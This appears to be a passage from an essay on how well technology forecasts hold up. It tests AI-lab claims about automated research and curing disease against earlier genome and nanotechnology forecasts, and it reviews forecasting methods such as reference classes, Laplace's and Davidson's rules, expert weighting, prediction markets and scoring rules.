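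In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, because such models lack basic learning abilities that people have. His forecast for 2030 therefore depends on automated research giving models those abilities.

The economist Tyler Cowen takes a middle position. He thinks one person with AI agents may soon match a whole think tank, but he calls it "very, very, very wrong" to expect people to rebuild their institutions in a year or two. Physical work may take longer still. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* records a debate about when AI could sustain itself without people. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought this was nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thought it might never happen. They disagreed partly about robots and about skills workers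 have never written down.

Both comparisons can hold at once, as they did for the genome, when the price of sequencing collapsed but most patients noticed no difference. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI will do all white-collar work before 2028, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it will automate AI research by then, because AI companies can reorganise themselves without waiting for anyone else. If they succeed, the resulting systems may also make adaptation faster than it was for electricity.

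### Curing most diseases

AI companies come closest to repeating the promises made for the genome when they make forecasts about medicine. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei wrote that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He thought it might prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases and cut cancer deaths by 95% or more. In April 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and a drug-discovery company, told CBS's *60 Minutes* that AI might help cure all disease, "maybe within the next decade or so".

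Amodei's forecast is easier to score than the promise President Clinton made in 2000, because it includes a figure for cancer and a period of 5 to 10 years. That period begins only when powerful AI arrives. If that happens in early 2027, as Anthropic expected, the cures are due between 2032 and 2037.

AI changes some steps in drug development much more than others:

| Step | Without AI | What AI changes |
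|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target in the body | Most targets turn out to be poor choices | Searches far more data, but only trials can confirm the choice |
| Designing a drug | Several years | Can cut this to months |
| Laboratory and animal tests | Months to years | Predicts some failures, but the tests remain |
| First trial phase | 52% pass | 80–90% in early results |
| Second trial phase | 29% pass | About 40% in early results |
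| Third phase and approval | 58% pass, then 91% | Can help to find patients and prepare documents |
| Manufacturing, payment and use | Often years | Little so far |

The early results come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) by Jayatunga and colleagues, which covered only a small number of drugs. If the improvement holds and later steps stay the same, the chance that a drug entering trials wins approval would rise from about 8% to about 18%. Companies would get more than twice as many approved drugs from the same number of trials, a large gain but far short of curing every disease.

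The time trials take is the bigger problem for Hassabis's date. Approved drugs have taken an average of 10.5 years to go from the first human trial to approval. At that pace, a drug approved by April 2035 would have had to enter trials by late 2024, before Hassabis made his forecast. Even instant drug design would not help unless trials also became much shorter.

Amodei anticipated this objection, arguing that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that trials of better drugs would show a benefit sooner. Trials of more effective drugs do need fewer patients. Suppose 20% of patients recover without treatment. To detect the effect of a drug that raises this to 25%, researchers need about 1,100 patients in each group, but for one that raises it to 80% they need only about ten.

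A small trial can still take a long time. Doctors need years to learn whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease, because healthy people take years to develop it. Side effects can also appear late, as leukaemia did in children in the early gene therapy trials. Faster trials are most plausible for severe illnesses in which patients soon get visibly better or worse.

The number of diseases is another obstacle. In recent years American regulators have approved about 50 new drugs a year. At ten times that rate, they would approve about 5,000 in a decade, but there are thousands of diseases, many new drugs treat diseases that already have a drug, and most drugs don't cure the diseases they treat.

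Rentosertib, a drug for the fatal lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is an early test of these claims. Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and design the molecule, using AI for both. In a phase 2 trial with 71 patients in China, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while the average for those on a placebo fell by 20 millilitres. The groups were small and the trial was short.

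Insilico announced in September 2026 that it had treated the first patient in a phase 3 trial. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well. The first people received the drug in late 2021, so human testing would have taken about eight or nine years by then, only a little less than average. AI saved time mainly before the trials began.

An ordinary drug at this stage has about a 53% chance of approval, so one success or failure will reveal little about AI-designed drugs in general. Approval would show that AI can help find a useful medicine for a disease that existing drugs only slow down. To support Amodei's forecast, later drugs would also have to get through trials much faster than rentosertib has.

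## Which forecasting methods would have helped

People who forecast assemblers and cures in the 1990s could have used better methods, several of which were already published. Researchers have since tested some of them, but mostly on construction projects and on political events a few months away. There is little direct evidence of how well any method predicts the arrival of a new technology decades ahead. The case for each method therefore rests partly on whether it would have changed a forecast that went wrong.

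### Looking up similar projects

Reference-class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. Kahneman and Tversky argued in 1979 that the biggest source of error in forecasting may be the habit of making one best guess and ignoring how widely past results have varied. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed their idea into a tool for planners. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) describes how the planner finds a group of similar past projects, works out the spread of their costs or completion times, and sees where the new project is likely to fall. The planner then moves the original guess towards the group's average and widens the range around it, according to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013).

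The best evidence for reference class forecasting comes from infrastructure. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared Britain, which used the method, with the United States, which did not. British projects beat their target for finishing within budget by 12%, while American projects fell 17% short of theirs. The two countries differ in other ways, so the method may not explain the whole gap. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) used data from real projects and found the method more accurate than the most common alternatives for both cost and time. The American Planning Association recommended it in 2005, according to *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013).

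This method would have helped most with French Anderson's 1999 forecast that virtually every disease would have a gene therapy within 20 years. Most drugs that enter trials fail, and those that succeed take about ten years. Even if one gene therapy in five had succeeded, covering a thousand diseases would have taken about 5,000 candidates, nearly all of them in trials by 2009 to be ready in time. Anderson could have made this calculation without knowing which specific obstacles gene therapy would face.

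A planner can compare a new road with many earlier ones, but nobody had built anything much like an assembler. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says that choosing the right reference class "involves both art and science".

### Counting the years without success

Laplace's rule needs only the number of years that people have tried and failed, so forecasters don't have to find similar projects. After *n* such years, the rule gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) that someone will succeed within the next *m* years.

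*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) shows how badly Laplace's rule of succession can go wrong. At the start of a project, the rule gives a 91% chance of success within ten years if the forecaster counts each year as one attempt. Counting each month as an attempt raises the chance to 99%, although nothing about the project has changed.

In the simplest form of Davidson's rule, a project's chance of success in its first year is 1/*N*. After *n* years without success, its chance of succeeding within the next *m* years is *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). Laplace's rule is the special case where *N* is 2. A new project has an even chance of succeeding within *N* − 1 years.

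Davidson looked at four reference classes to choose *N* for human-level AI. He thought the most informative was ambitious technologies that an established scientific field was openly trying to build. He listed 11 such successes, which had taken a median of 75 years. They suggested a first-year chance of about 1 in 50, but a list of successes leaves out the failures, so he also gave a more conservative figure of 1 in 300. By comparison, Drexler's fifteen-year answer to Al Gore in 1992 put major applications only 26 years after Drexler's first paper.

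Nobody has shown that Davidson's method makes forecasts more accurate, and he calls many of his inputs highly subjective. He estimated an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He deliberately excluded evidence about how close AI already is to human level and how fast it is improving. That made his estimate a reasonable starting point in 2021, but a forecaster who relied on it alone in late 2026 would ignore most of the evidence.

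### Splitting a forecast into stages

Another approach is to list the steps a technology needs, estimate the chance of each one assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, and multiply the estimates. This would have helped with Francis Collins's 1999 story about John, the patient who learned his risk of five illnesses. For John's tests to work, researchers had to find the genes, the genes had to have large effects, and doctors had to use the results. Writing down these steps would have shown Collins that his forecast depended on the genes having large effects, which nobody had established.

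There is less evidence for thinking in stages than for using reference classes. Davidson compared models with and without stages. In the staged models, the chance of success was very low in the early years, rose to a peak and then slowly declined. After a few decades, the two kinds of model agreed to within a factor of two. Thinking in stages therefore matters most when a project is young, which is when Drexler and Anderson made their boldest forecasts.

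### An assembler within fifteen years, as seen from 1992

The three methods give very different answers to the same question. If someone in 1992 wanted to use Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of a working assembler by 2007, they first had to decide when the attempts began. They could count from 1959, when the physicist Richard Feynman suggested in a talk that people might one day arrange atoms one by one. That gives 33 years without success and a chance of 15/(33 + 15 + 1), or about 31%. If they counted from 1981, when Drexler published *Molecular Engineering*, they would have 11 years without success and a chance of 15/(11 + 15 + 1), or about 56%.

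A forecaster who split the problem into stages might have listed five: a tool that performs one reaction, a full set of tools, an arm steady enough to aim them, an error rate low enough for long sequences, and a machine that combines all of these. If each stage has a 70% chance of being finished in time, given that the earlier ones were, the chance of finishing all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

| Method | Counting from 1959 | Counting from 1981 |
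|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 31% | 56% |
| Davidson's rule, first-year chance of 1 in 50 | 15% | 20% |
| Davidson's rule, first-year chance of 1 in 300 | 4% | 5% |
| Five steps at 70% each | 17% | 17% |

Under Laplace's rule, the choice of starting point nearly doubles the answer. Oddly, the later start makes the assembler look closer, because it leaves fewer failures to count. Neither date marks the start of serious work, since no team was trying to build an assembler in either year. Under Davidson's rule, the starting point hardly matters, but the assumed chance of success in the first year matters a lot. That is an improvement, because a forecaster can at least look for evidence about how often ambitious projects succeed.

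Davidson also tried counting researchers' working years instead of calendar years, which roughly doubled his central estimate for AI because the field was growing fast. The same method would have lowered the estimate for assemblers in 1992, because hardly anyone was working on the problem and fifteen more years would have brought few real attempts. A large research budget would have brought many more, so Gore should have received two probabilities, one with the budget and one without.

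The 17% is no more reliable than the other figures. It is correct only if each 70% already takes the success of the earlier steps into account. People often judge each step separately and then multiply as though the steps were independent. Suppose a well-funded programme has an even chance of appearing, and each step has a 95% chance of success with the programme and 45% without it. Each step then has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all five succeed is about 40%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together.

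The estimate also depends on the number of steps. If the forecaster divides the same project into ten steps and again gives each a 70% chance, the estimate falls below 3%.

No assembler existed in 2007, but we can't tell from one outcome which of these methods was best. The calculations would still have been useful to Gore's committee. All but one of the probabilities in the table are below a third, so a listener who had used almost any of these methods would have thought an assembler within 15 years was unlikely.

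### Choosing and training the forecasters

The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a way to decide how much weight to give each expert's judgement. The organiser asks the experts test questions from their own field, to which only the organiser knows the answers. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the answer 90% of the time. Experts receive more weight if their ranges contain the answers about that often, especially if the ranges are also narrow. The worst performers may receive none.

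In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke checked the method on 33 studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to evaluate them. The weighted forecasts scored better overall than a plain average in 26 of the studies. They did better because their ranges were much narrower, though they were somewhat less well calibrated.

Cooke's method might have improved the GeneSweep betting pool. An organiser could have asked the bettors how long a typical human gene is, or how many genes a laboratory was about to report on a newly sequenced chromosome. Lee Rowen, who had noticed that genes were longer than people thought, would probably have done well, and giving her guess more weight would have lowered the average. The method is harder to apply to the 1995 *Wired* panel. Its members could have answered test questions about chemistry, but knowing chemistry may not help anyone predict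 when somebody will invent a machine.

Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock tried to improve the forecasters. Their Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers for a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. They assigned the volunteers at random to work alone or in teams, and gave some a lesson of under an hour on calibration, base rates and common biases. The lesson reduced forecasting errors by roughly 6–11%, and teams did better than people working alone.

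Long Now's summary of a 2015 talk by Tetlock lists other methods that worked. Diverse teams helped, as did giving extra weight to the best individuals. The project also moved its average forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. If everyone puts the chances at around 66%, the real chances are probably higher, because each person may have a different piece of the evidence.

That last method would have made the forecast worse on a question such as whether humans have more than 50,000 genes, because it would have added confidence to a mistake the experts shared.

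Muehlhauser points out that most of the project's questions covered one to six months, so its results may not carry over to forecasts of decades. Still, calibration training might have helped the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which called molecular manufacturing almost certain by 2020. The training teaches people to ask whether they would expect to be right in 19 out of 20 such cases.

### Bets and markets

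A bet forces two people to agree on a test and gives both a reason to say what they really think. *Scientific wagers* (Giles, 2002) describes the best-known example. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich and two colleagues that five metals would become cheaper by 1990. They tracked an imaginary $200 worth of each metal, and the total value fell by $576. Ehrlich's side paid, but the bet didn't settle the larger dispute, because Ehrlich still denied that resources were becoming more plentiful and said the metals had been a poor measure.

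The Long Bets Foundation, which arranges bets on the distant future, requires a stake of at least $1,000 and gives the winnings to charity. Its co-founder Kevin Kelly told Giles that people make irresponsible predictions because they normally face no consequences for being wrong.

In a prediction market, many people can bet on the same question and change their minds as news arrives. The economist Robin Hanson helped to develop the idea in the early 1990s. If a coupon that pays $1 when an event happens sells for 36 cents, the price suggests a 36% chance. In late 2002, a claim that someone would clone an adult human by 2005 sold for that price on the Foresight Exchange, which used pretend money, but nobody did so by then.

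Prediction markets have a good record on short-term questions, but they are not clearly better than a careful survey. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues compared the two during the Good Judgment tournament. The market was more accurate than a simple average of people's stated probabilities, but less accurate than an average that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records.

Long-range questions are harder for prediction markets because they tie up traders' money for years. A trader who can earn 5% a year elsewhere should pay no more than 48 cents today for a coupon that is certain to pay $1 in 15 years. Unless the market pays interest on the money it holds, its prices on these questions will be a poor guide to what traders believe.

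If Gore had offered Drexler an even-money bet in 1992, Drexler's reply would have shown whether "would not be surprising" meant something closer to 25% or to 60%, which is the main uncertainty about his answer.

### Writing the test in advance

Written criteria would have settled whether the genetic tests Collins predicted were "available" in 2010. They could have required that, by the end of that year, doctors could order tests for at least 12 illnesses that each affect more than 1% of Americans, and that each test identified half of the people who would later develop the illness while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of everyone else. His forecast clearly failed by that standard.

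*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) describes a good way to check a forecasting question's wording. A clairvoyant should be able to answer the question without asking what any of it means.

The forecaster also needs a scoring date and a scoring rule. Tetlock and colleagues mainly use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, so a 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true belief. On the 1992 assembler question, a forecast of 56% would have scored 0.31 and one of 17% would have scored 0.03. A single score proves little, though, because someone who always expects new technologies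 to fail would have scored better than either.

Forecasts are much easier to score if the scoring is planned in advance. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people who made even the most prominent long-range forecasts had ever checked them. Later scorers often can't find the right data. For example, a 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources that scorers found counted only people aged 15 and over. One of Tetlock's own forecasts is also hard to check. In the 2015 talk, he gave a 70% chance that within ten years American national intelligence estimates would contain ten times as many numerical probabilities as they had in 2005. The ten years have passed, but most of those documents are secret.

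The evidence that scheduled scoring improves accuracy is suggestive at best. Luu found that the more accurate forecasters in his collection tended to have learned from their errors, but they also knew their subjects deeply. Jacob Steinhardt's forecasts of AI test scores improved greatly after one year of feedback, though that is only one case.

### Forecasts beyond ten years

Most of this evidence concerns short-range forecasts. The few studies of long-range forecasts disagree. Fye and colleagues found low success rates, while Kott and Perconti found high ones. Kott and Perconti describe two other encouraging results. William Halal's forecasting project reported that its ten-year forecasts were typically off by one to three years. In another study, forecasters in 1981 predicted that nine possible developments in mental health care would happen and that nine others would not. Thirty years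 later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. Someone tossing a coin would do that well about 5% of the time.

Tetlock and colleagues ran the most careful study of long-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which countries' borders would change. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

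Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, scored each group on how often its forecasters gave a higher probability to a country that changed than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect discrimination would score 1.

| Question | Forecasters | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | Specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
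| New nuclear powers | Generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes | Both groups | About 0.86 | About 0.75 |

The specialists on nuclear weapons lost almost no accuracy over 25 years. On average they gave Pakistan a 71% chance of building a bomb and North Korea 72%, while the generalists gave each about 50%. The specialists also gave lower probabilities than the generalists to most of the countries that never built one, so they were not just giving every country a higher chance. Being a specialist made no difference on questions about borders.

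These results come from a small and rather favourable test. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Only three countries became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock had also chosen things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance.

Averaging people's forecasts helped most at 25 years, probably because individual guesses contain more random error that far ahead. Many people also failed to account for how risk accumulates over time. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance in the first five years should give it a 41% chance over 25 years if the risk stays constant, but most forecasters in this position gave less. The nuclear specialists came closest to the correct figure.

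The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that specialists did better on nuclear weapons than on borders because expertise helps when the causes of an event are regular but not obvious to everyone. Specialists know which technical means and political motives a country needs to build a bomb, but borders change for many reasons. The first assembler is harder still to forecast, because there were no earlier assemblers to learn from. The study therefore gives more support to long-range forecasts of how an existing technology will spread than to forecasts of when somebody will invent a new one.

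### Errors that no method would have caught

When a whole field shares a wrong belief, combining its members' opinions in a better way can't remove the error. Even the lowest bet in the GeneSweep pool was a third above today's count, so any weighted average of the bets would also have been too high. Giles wrote his article more than a year after the draft sequence came out, and ended it with a tip to bet on 31,789, which was also too high.

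The outside view fails when the future is unlike anything in the reference class. Looking at history would not have helped the researchers who expected AI to need until about 2054 to solve a great mathematical problem. Davidson cites a finding that a well-known unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. At that rate, the chance that a human or a machine would solve one of the six remaining Millennium problems by September 2026 was about 6%. The rate fairly summarized what human mathematicians had done, but it contained no information about AI.

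New inventions cause the same trouble. In 2000 no forecaster could have worked out from past drug trials that CRISPR was coming.

Forecasters can still prepare for such errors. Collins could have made one forecast about genetic tests for a world in which a few powerful genes cause most common illnesses and another for a world in which hundreds of weak ones do, without knowing which was true. The right scoring rule can also discourage forecasters from dismissing unlikely events. Under the Brier score, someone who gave 1% to an event that happened is penalized only slightly more than someone who gave 10% (0.98 against 0.81). Under a logarithmic rule, their penalty is twice as large as the other forecaster's (4.6 against 2.3). Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic rule for catastrophes, where being surprised does the most harm.

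### What AI forecasters use now

People who forecast AI already use several of these methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, describes the main ones as they stood in early 2026:

| Method | Example | Result for roughly human-level AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of researchers | AI Impacts, 2023 | Median of 2047 | Answers change by decades with the wording |
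| Crowd forecasting | Metaculus, a forecasting website | Median of about 2070 in 2020, about 2033 by early 2026 | Uses an easier test than many definitions |
| Model based on computing power | Ajeya Cotra's 2020 comparison with the brain | Median of about 2050, nearer 2030 with newer data | Estimates of the brain's computing power differ enormously |
| Extending a trend | METR's measure of task length | No date until someone picks a finish line | Can't predict a sudden jump or a plateau |

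Some evidence supports relying on explicit models. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) studied five well-known cases and concluded that models did better than expert judgement. But the RAND review warns that single teams or individuals built most of the influential models, and that outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce them. A second team that rebuilt a model from scratch might find errors like the one in the graph published with *AI 2027*.

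The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, runs panels that combine experts with skilled generalists. It also brings together people who disagree about AI to work out why, and it is looking for ways to reward honest forecasts about the distant future. The AI Futures Project regularly grades its own scenario, while few of the earlier insiders graded their forecasts.

The most obvious missing method is Cooke's, which weights experts by how well they answer test questions. The RAND review finds no evidence-based way to decide how much weight to give AI researchers relative to good general forecasters, and test questions could provide some of that evidence. In the 2022 tournament, the experts forecast AI test scores better than the general forecasters did, which is a reason to trust them somewhat more on that subject.

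Company forecasts would benefit most from a written test. OpenAI could publish the probability that it will have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and name outside judges to decide whether it has succeeded. To pass, the system might have to choose and complete ten research projects without human help, with at least five rated good enough for a leading conference by judges who don't know where the work came from.
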